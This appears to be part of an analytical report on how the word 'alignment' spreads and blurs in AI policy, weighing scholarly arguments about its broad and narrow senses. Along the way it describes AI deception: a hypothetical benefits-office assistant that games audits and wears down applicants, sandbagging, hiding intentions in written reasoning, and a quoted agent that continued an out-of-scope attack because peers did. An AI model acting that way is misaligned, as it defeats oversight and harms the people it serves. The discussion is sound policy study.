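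But NIST was reporting on its own work, and the advocacy group wanted the centre to survive, so neither is a neutral source. CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised doubts about what NIST could still do. In his statement, Lutnick listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as demonstrable risks, but he mentioned hidden malicious behaviour only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. The announced tasks did not include looking for a concealed aim that an American developer had accidentally put into its own model, though nothing in the statement prevented the centre from doing so.

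In Britain, by contrast, research on misaligned systems grew under the new name. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project five months after the change. Both governments dropped the word "safety" in the same half-year, but the original concern fared quite differently in each country. Funding, staffing and political instructions seem to have mattered more than the name.

The term "safety" ran into trouble because it was so broad. American conservatives associated it with efforts to control what chatbots say about race, sex and politics, but it also covered the worry about catastrophe. When officials narrowed the term, they removed the work on bias and kept the work on weapons and hacking. Anyone who cared only about extinction might have considered that a fair outcome in Britain and a partial one in America.

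"Alignment" has not drawn the same hostility so far. The Trump administration attacked "woke" AI without using the word "alignment", and in September 2026 six companies promised the president that they would monitor the alignment of their models. Hostility could grow if people start to hear "aligned with our values" as a demand that AI follow somebody else's values. Researchers would then have to choose, as British officials did with "safety", between defending the word and doing the work under another name.

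### Comparing the cases

| Term | Concern behind it | Who broadened it, and why | What happened to the concern | How far it resembles alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build with molecules and might copy themselves | Scientists and officials, to cover a large research programme | Little funding; a place in one mandated study | Partly: money went to work under a shared name, but critics thought the danger impossible |
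| Gain-of-function | Laboratory viruses that could start a pandemic | Officials borrowed a phrase that was already broad | Stricter rules, with uncertain limits | Partly: officials had to define the danger separately from the word |
| Biodiversity | Extinction and the loss of nature's variety | Its own promoters, to gain public and political support | A treaty and much funding, but missed targets | Weakly: most remedies for the broad problem also help with the narrow one |
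| AI safety | Catastrophe from very capable AI | Researchers, then companies and governments, as AI spread | Testing continued; alignment research grew in Britain | Closely: the same field, institutions and often people |

This section covers these four terms because people argue about them, so they are not a random sample. A term that broadened without annoying anyone leaves no complaints to trace. Other terms, such as "sustainability" or "cybersecurity", might show a different balance of help and harm. Much of the testimony also comes from people with a stake in the story, including Drexler on nanotechnology and Wilson on biodiversity.

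Factors other than terminology also shaped each case. Molecular assemblers faced a scientific objection unrelated to vocabulary. Laboratory accidents and then a pandemic drove the rules on pathogens. Interest in extinction was rising before anyone used the word "biodiversity", and the American AI safety institute was renamed after a change of president. Comparing four cases with at least as many rival explanations cannot isolate the effect of a word.

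These verdicts also depend on when they are made. "Biodiversity" looked like a very successful name in 1992, but less so after the 2020 targets were missed. "Alignment" has been in policy documents for about a decade. When "nanotechnology" had been in popular use for roughly that long, most scientists still declined to call their work by that name.

A historian could do better by listing every technical term that entered the Congressional Record in a given period, such as the 1990s. People who did not know what happened to each term could judge how far its meaning had spread, and other researchers could then trace the related funding and laws. This would include the dull cases, in which a term's meaning changed but no one's funding did.

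## Arguments that a broad meaning helps or harms

Nobody has measured how the word "alignment" affects policy, so defenders and critics of its broad use argue mostly from how words work in general. Their arguments still have implications for what policy documents contain. If a loose word brings rival groups together, for example, some documents should contain measures that each group wanted for its own reasons. The critics also contradict one another, since some think the word makes AI look safer than it is and others think it makes AI look more powerful and frightening.

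### Cooperation without agreement

The main argument for a broad meaning comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted specimens to study evolution. The amateur collectors cared about conservation or hoped to make a profit, according to *Boundary Objects*, a short account of the case.

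These people never had to agree on what the museum was for. They were all interested in the same animals and Californian habitats, though these meant different things to each of them. Star and Griesemer called such shared things "boundary objects", which are flexible enough to suit each group's needs but "robust enough to maintain a common identity" as they pass between groups. They concluded that people can do scientific work together without consensus.

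The political argument for a broad meaning of alignment is that governments act on AI only when groups with different worries support the same measure. Those groups will not soon agree on which worry matters most, but they can support the measure anyway if each takes "alignment" to include its own worry. A broad meaning would then lead to more action on misalignment than a narrow one that few people share.

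Nobody seems to have applied the concept of boundary objects to "alignment" itself. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, applies it to "AI safety", and treats Biden's 2023 executive order as a product of the shared word, since the order put civil rights, jobs and biosecurity under one heading. But Wang also describes differences that a shared word can hide. In its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the White House called for "safe" systems with discrimination and bias in mind, while California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered models that might cause mass casualties. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Limits on selling advanced chips to China can also pass as a safety measure, although rivalry with China may raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

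*Bridging the Gap* (2021) makes a similar proposal. It recommends that people who work on near-term AI risks and people who work on long-term ones form "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same rule without agreeing on their reasons for it. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) suggests five topics on which the two groups could cooperate, including "social value alignment", or how to align AI with the values of many different groups. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists what the two groups already share, including support for many of the same policies and a low opinion of how seriously technology companies take ethics.

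In the benefits office, a campaigner against discrimination and a researcher worried about concealed aims could both demand that outside auditors see the assistant's files, but they would want the auditors to look for different things. If the office could afford only one audit, they would have to argue over what it should cover. This is presumably the kind of trouble the summary refers to when it warns that these agreements can be "brittle".

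If the argument is right, documents that use "alignment" broadly should contain measures for more than one of these groups. The EU's code of practice does, since it covers both conflict with human values and loss of control.

The best reply to the argument comes from Star, who helped invent the concept of boundary objects. In *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière ! Réflexions sur l'origine d'un concept* (2010), she objected that people who borrow the concept often notice only that a boundary object can mean different things to different groups. The object also has to fit the groups' work, and the groups have to move back and forth between a loose shared version and precise versions of their own. At the museum, Grinnell gave collectors exact rules for gathering and describing specimens, and Star and Griesemer credited the museum's success to these standard methods as well as to boundary objects.

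By that test, the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent" was merely flexible. Britain's Alignment Project is closer to the museum example, because ministers used the word loosely while the rules specified exactly what applicants had to study.

### Umbrella terms and money

A broad term can also attract funding. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, use "umbrella term" for a label, such as "nanotechnology", that groups varied research and links it to something the public cares about. The label helps scientists who need money for their projects reach agreements with ministries that want useful research to fund.

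At first the deal mostly benefits the scientists, who get money and freedom to follow their interests. Later the funders expect something in return. In the Netherlands, a nanotechnology consortium that ran from 2003 to 2010 could present its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to tie much of its research to energy, water, health and food. Politicians also pressed for 15% of the budget to go to research related to the possible risks of nanotechnology.

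That last detail is encouraging for people who care about misalignment. The label attracted money, and public worry about the label then directed some of it towards work on hazards. But "risks of nanotechnology" could mean a toxic coating as easily as Drexler's self-copying machines. Rip and Voß also describe how the label's success hurt Drexler. After the American government put large sums behind the word "nanotechnology" in 2000, it mattered who could claim it, and the mainstream of the field began calling his project "science fiction".

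Changes in calls for alignment research proposals are therefore worth watching. Researchers who study concealed aims in AI systems should do well at first. If funders then demand relevance to productivity or public services, some of that research may no longer qualify. The British government already presents alignment research as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, though it has not made this a condition of funding.

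### Thick alignment

The sociologist Alondra Nelson defends a broad meaning as correct, whether or not it is useful. She was acting head of the White House science office under Biden and led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Overview of the Ethics in AI Annual Lecture with Alondra Nelson* quotes her as calling the usual approach to alignment "much too narrow a response" to the challenges of AI.

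Nelson calls her alternative "thick alignment", after the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description". A thin description of a wink says only that an eyelid closed, while a thick one explains that a man winked at his friend to share a joke. Nelson uses "thin alignment" to mean encoding values in a system by technical means. Thick alignment also includes who uses the system, what they use it for, who profits and who has power over whom.

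She reasons that a system's effects depend on where people use it, and that no use is neutral between values. She adds that society is still negotiating which values should count, and that the people affected should take part. If she is right, examining a model on its own cannot establish that it is aligned. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes a joint article that makes a similar case about AI safety.

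Nelson's main example is chatbots. In the podcast interview *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, Nelson and Green (2026) discuss young people who became attached to chatbots and in some cases harmed themselves. Nelson thinks companies had aligned these chatbots to some degree, since they gave fairly reliable outputs for a range of inputs. But people then used them as therapists and companions, which she thinks a thicker approach would have anticipated.

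She does not claim that it would prevent every harm. Her model is the programme on ethical, legal and social implications that accompanied the Human Genome Project. That programme did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but after years of discussion the international community could say almost at once that this was wrong. There was no such quick agreement when parents blamed a chatbot for a child's suicide, and people argued about whose fault it was.

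Thick alignment would work better in the benefits office than one might expect. The assistant can fool the auditors by predicting which files they will open, but the applicants it wears down know about its endless requests for bank statements, and anyone who interviewed a random group of them would soon hear about it. Interviews only help when the victims already exist and know that something is wrong, so they would not expose a system that behaves well towards everyone until it has enough power to stop.

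Consultation is part of Nelson's proposal, so a document that adopts her broad definition should say whose values count and how officials will find out what those values are. For the Blueprint, her team spent about a year consulting the public, and each member kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high school students. Schumer's call to make algorithms "align with our values" included no such procedure, although he did plan forums with experts.

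### Harm by reassurance

David Krueger, who works on preventing human extinction by AI, thinks the word "alignment" has become dangerous. He argues in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that "aligned" sounds as if it means "safe to rely on", while researchers use it for several weaker claims, so listeners become more confident than the evidence allows. He says the confusions he discusses all make the situation "seem better than it is".

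Krueger distinguishes alignment from assurance. When a company says its model is very aligned, Krueger thinks this means only that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. Training works by trial and error, like teaching a dog with treats, so nobody can directly check what goals the model has learned.

People also confuse intended behaviour with trustworthy values. A translation app only needs to translate on request, but an agent that acts on its own initiative also needs trustworthy values, because its owner may give it a great deal of power and be unable to take it back. How closely its values would have to match the owner's is an open question. Krueger expects such agents to become popular anyway because they are more useful.

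Finally, success in aligning today's models may be weak evidence that superintelligence can be aligned. A smarter system might "play nice" to trick the people testing it. Companies also plan to have AI build its successors, which could work quite differently from present models and need different alignment methods.

Suppose a contractor tells a minister that the benefits office's new AI assistant is aligned. The contractor may mean only that the assistant followed instructions in a demonstration, but the minister may think that someone has proved the claim, and that both this version and next year's will treat applicants decently.

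Krueger's distinctions are sound, but his claim that the errors all point in one direction seems true only of the word "aligned". "Misaligned" can exaggerate a danger, for example when someone applies it to a chatbot that swears. The Bletchley Declaration mentions alignment only as a source of risk, so its use of the term is unlikely to reassure readers. Krueger's argument fits texts that treat alignment as something a product has or a company can deliver. If it is right, such texts should require little evidence. The White House accord of September 2026 partly supports this prediction, because it provides for outside audits but does not appear to specify what the auditors should look for.

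Krueger gives no example of an official whom the word misled. He also recalls that many AI researchers once thought the problems he worked on were silly, but changed their minds very quickly when GPT-3 made alignment a practical problem. The technology probably did more to change their minds than the word did, but the word's looser meaning was spreading at the same time.

### Harm by misdirection

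Jha and colleagues argue that a measure can advance alignment in one sense and set it back in another, which would make reassurance more damaging. They argue that officials who don't know about the different senses can't tell which one they are paying for. Such officials may pay for the wrong one, or for something that makes their main worry worse.

Their leading example is "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up. A model that invents a benefits rule may mislead thousands of people, so someone worried about misinformation will want to train it to stop. This training makes the model more competent, which is good if the model has no aim of its own. But if it has one, a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, helps it pursue that aim. It may get better at noticing when someone is testing it, or at "sandbagging", deliberately doing badly on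 a test.

The assistant in the benefits office cannot plan around audits while it makes up their dates, but it can once the contractor has stopped it from making things up.

The example shows that a conflict is possible, but not how large or common it is. Jha and colleagues propose that researchers measure how much reducing hallucination increases the abilities a scheming model would need. Even if the effect is large, the sensible response would be to add safeguards as models become more accurate, rather than let them keep making things up. An official would have to know about both dangers to think of that.

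Two other examples from Jha and colleagues involve the performance sense. The first is that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, which they offer as a case where training for better results in one area, such as mathematics, can come with new faults elsewhere. The second is that developers may train a model to keep offensive or suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. Its output then looks better, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

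They apply the argument to the EU's AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" and calls for evaluating models with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". They say the Act does not separate the senses of alignment, so officials who order alignment audits have no principled basis for choosing between tests for demographic bias and tests of whether a model can copy itself. Officials worried about AI takeover might receive a report on bias, or the reverse.

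This criticism of the Act's wording is fair, but it overstates the practical problem. The words about intent are in a recital, which also names bias and self-replication as risks. The binding duty is to assess systemic risks, so nobody has to work out which tests to run from the word "alignment". The code of practice later supplied the distinctions that the Act lacks. The criticism is stronger for a company that hasn't signed the code, or for a country that copies the phrase without writing a code of its own.

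Jha and colleagues answer three objections, including that a single ideal of alignment covers all these concerns and that the disputes are only about values. They reply that no single ideal can unite aims when progress on one undoes progress on another. They also argue that the disputes are partly about facts, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover and people who put other concerns first must therefore consider one implausible.

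Neither half of this reply quite works. A drug can relieve pain but cause addiction, yet doctors regard both relieving pain and avoiding addiction as part of treating patients well. A person who thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely in fifty years might still give priority to people whom automated systems are harming now. That person and a researcher at MIRI disagree about values, even if they agree on the probability.

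The next objection is that the aims conflict too rarely for the conflicts to matter. Jha and colleagues find this more plausible. They accept that removing harmful material from training data and having outsiders evaluate models can serve several aims at once. But an outside evaluator still has to decide what to test, and Jha and colleagues have not found a good argument in the literature that the aims are broadly complementary. Their doubt is reasonable, though they also have no count of how often the aims conflict.

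A third objection is that the paper has no data from research trends, surveys or citations. The reply is that researchers need to separate the concepts before they can count anything. For instance, Roytburg and Miller's map of who works with whom can show that two communities rarely work together, but not whether their aims conflict.

If the argument is right, some documents should name one danger but require tests for another. Guidance that warns of AI escaping human control but calls only for accuracy checks would be a clear example. A rule that requires bias tests because its drafters were worried about bias would not support the argument, even if it used the word "alignment" often.

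### Harm by deniability

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that somebody benefits from the confusion, which the arguments above present as a misfortune. Most words have several related meanings (polysemy), and this is usually harmless. Polysemy becomes "strategic" when a speaker gains by letting different audiences understand a word differently, or by being able to later deny having meant one of its senses.

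According to LaCroix and colleagues, "alignment" makes the public and policymakers think of moral harmony between machines and people, but developers measure it by narrow stand-ins, such as a score that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. A company can benefit from the trust that the moral meaning brings, then fall back on the technical meaning when someone complains. The researchers call this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". Roytburg and Miller mention a related complaint, "safetywashing", about the use of benchmark scores as proxies for ethical standards.

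This can happen without anyone lying. An engineer might write that a new assistant is "more aligned", meaning that its score rose. A press officer repeats the phrase because it sounds good, and a minister takes it to mean that the assistant shares the public's values. The company thereby gains trust it did not earn. LaCroix and colleagues call this strategic because the misunderstanding is foreseeable and the company has an incentive not to correct it. They compare it to a political dogwhistle, which still works when the person repeating it does not know what it signals.

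They also point out that programmers used to call unintended behaviour a bug. Calling it "misalignment" recasts a product defect as a mismatch between human values and a machine's objectives. The difference could matter to the benefits office, which might expect its contractor to fix a defect for free but regard a conflict of values as an unsolved problem.

The word "bug" does leave something out, though, because a program with an ordinary bug doesn't write that it is about to exceed its instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called the breach a "misalignment incident". One of the AI agents involved noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".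 Even people who doubt that the agent understood anything may want a word for this kind of failure.

LaCroix and colleagues think that words such as "agent", "intelligence" and "alignment" encourage both panic and hype, and that stories about superintelligence depend on them. Krueger disagrees, and thinks "alignment" conceals a real danger of that kind. Both could be right about different audiences, since the same word might reassure a minister who is buying an AI assistant and alarm a newspaper reader.

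If the argument about deniability is right, companies can be expected to use "alignment" freely in public promises and to define it narrowly, or omit it, wherever a court or customer could hold them to it. The September 2026 accord fits this prediction, since it is voluntary and leaves the word undefined. Anthropic's share prospectus fits less well, because it lists misalignment as something that could cause real-world harm, and the company has legal reasons to disclose bad news there. Companies' incentive to exploit the word's moral connotations therefore seems to depend on the audience.

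OpenAI warned in 2022 that its models were "far from fully aligned". LaCroix and colleagues do not think such caveats justify calling the models aligned, because people predictably ignore them. A field that met this standard would have to give up much of its vocabulary.

### Doubts about the original meaning

All these critics assume that something worth protecting lies behind the word. Grietzer (2024), in an essay for the AI Objectives Institute based partly on writings by Jha, argues that the research meaning was already confused. Different people in the field use "the alignment problem" for six different problems:

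- preventing a takeover by AI agents
- making a system's reasoning intelligible to people
- getting systems to solve the problems people give them
- protecting people's ability to run their own lives
- teaching AI what people value
- making sure that AI has good effects on society in the long run

Calling all this one problem requires a theory of how the parts are connected, and Grietzer thinks the word "alignment" lets people hold such a theory without stating it. He looks most closely at what he calls the "Berkeley Model", after a research group in Berkeley. It divides advanced AIs into those that have learned what humans value and those that want to take over. In this model, teaching a machine human values is practically all that is needed for a good future.

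Grietzer doubts that this teaching is either necessary or sufficient. People can treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want from life, so decent behaviour may not require complete knowledge of someone's values. Knowledge doesn't guarantee decency either, since a good con artist understands what people want and uses it against them. The model also depends on engineers being able to learn how to give a machine a goal first and leave the choice of goal to others. But some goals may be much easier to instil than others. A contractor can train an assistant to close files far more easily than to be fair, so the available training method may determine which goal the assistant gets.

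His third complaint is that the model leaves out the setting. Market pressure could produce AI that is perfectly controllable but serves only a company's profits. Krueger makes the same point when he warns against equating "solve alignment" with preventing catastrophe, since AI might be aligned with institutions that do not care about people.

Grietzer also rejects a broader meaning. In his view, the phrase "institutional alignment problem" suggests that a good institution is one that gets everybody to carry out a plan drawn up in advance. He prefers to treat technical safety and institutional reform as two kinds of work, each with its own vocabulary.

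Großmann goes further, arguing that alignment is not well defined, that people cannot guarantee it even where they can define it, and that even guaranteed alignment would not make society safe.

Großmann objects to judging alignment by results. If nobody writes down beforehand what a system is supposed to do, almost any harm can later be called "unintended", and misalignment becomes an explanation for everything. This warning applies to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which covers systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Such a rule would be much easier to enforce if designers had to record their intentions before release. Großmann adds that AI can change the values by which people judge it. If applicants got used to sending five bank statements, they might come to think it reasonable, and the assistant would then appear aligned when judged by a survey of their values.

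Großmann's argument about guarantees relies partly on results from computer science. No procedure can always decide whether a sufficiently general program has a given non-trivial property of its behaviour, and alignment would be such a property. A finite number of tests cannot settle what a system will do in an unlimited number of other cases. These are worst-case results, as Großmann says, and they do not prevent engineers from verifying particular systems for particular purposes. His point about scale is harder to answer. Even an assistant that fails badly only once in a million decisions will do so about ten times a day if it makes ten million decisions daily.

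The claim that alignment is not sufficient is based on how systems interact. Großmann describes predictive policing software that sends more officers to a district, where they observe more crime, which leads the software to send still more. Each decision looks reasonable by itself. In another study he cites, teams of AI agents trained to follow ethical principles reached business goals more effectively than single agents, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. As Großmann acknowledges, that study did not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so it shows only that safety training may fail to carry over from one agent to a group.

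He concludes that "waiting for a solution" that may never come could delay measures that are already needed, such as helping public offices cope with floods of AI-written applications. As an example of treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all, he quotes MIRI's position that AI development should stop until the problem has been solved. But MIRI is a poor example of delay, since it wants governments to restrict AI now, before the problem is solved. His warning applies better to a government that funds alignment research and treats this as a reason to postpone regulation. Its documents would probably include money for research and praise for its promise, but no duties on developers.

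### What to say instead

If a ministry wrote, "We will buy only aligned AI assistants," the word "aligned" would be ambiguous. Critics have proposed several ways to avoid this ambiguity, and each would change the sentence differently.

| Proposal | The ministry's sentence, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Qualified terms | "We will buy only assistants that have passed separate tests for intent alignment and value alignment." |
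| "Aimability" and "goalcraft" | "Suppliers must prove their assistants' aimability. Parliament will decide the goalcraft." |
| Plain technical description | "We will buy only assistants whose answers a panel of claimants preferred in four comparisons out of five." |
| Loss of control | "We will buy only assistants that our staff can correct and shut down, even if the assistant acts to prevent it." |

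Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers say what they are aligning and to what, and use a narrower, qualified term, such as "preference alignment", for whatever an experiment measures. This keeps the link to existing research and takes almost no extra effort in a scientific paper, but specialists have been slow to do it. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviewed papers on language processing and sorted them by what they were trying to align systems with. The most common label was "underspecified". People who write ministers' speeches are unlikely to be more careful. The growing number of qualifiers may also confuse policymakers. Researchers already write about thick, collective, socioaffective, decolonial and bidirectional alignment, and an official who encounters all five may decide that the subject has no content.

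Another proposal is to replace "alignment" with two new words. "Aimability" would mean getting a system to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad. "Goalcraft" would mean working out which goals are worth giving it. Using two words makes it clearer that an obedient system can serve a bad purpose, and it gives the choice of goals its own name. However, the proposal doesn't separate the performance sense from the intent sense, since an assistant that cannot read payslips also fails to do what its user intends. It also assumes that the two tasks are largely independent, which Grietzer disputes. Because the words are unfamiliar, someone who searched for "aimability" would miss more than a decade of research on "alignment", and a law that used the new word would need as long a definition as one that used "alignment".

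LaCroix and colleagues prefer plain technical descriptions. They cite Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who complained in the 1970s that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested using a meaningless name, like G0034, and then seeing whether anybody could be convinced that the part understood anything. A ministry that bought assistants by their scores would know what it was getting, but only in the respects that somebody had already learned to measure. The original worry was that a system could score well while pursuing something else, and scores alone can't describe that problem.

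The remaining option is to refer directly to loss of control, as California's SB 53 does when it refers to a model evading its developer. Legislators understand the phrase without training, and it names an event that a company can report. It can still cause misunderstandings, because the EU's code and the International AI Safety Report set different thresholds for it. It also does not cover the assistant that wears applicants down, which any supervisor could easily switch off, or the minister who ordered one like it.
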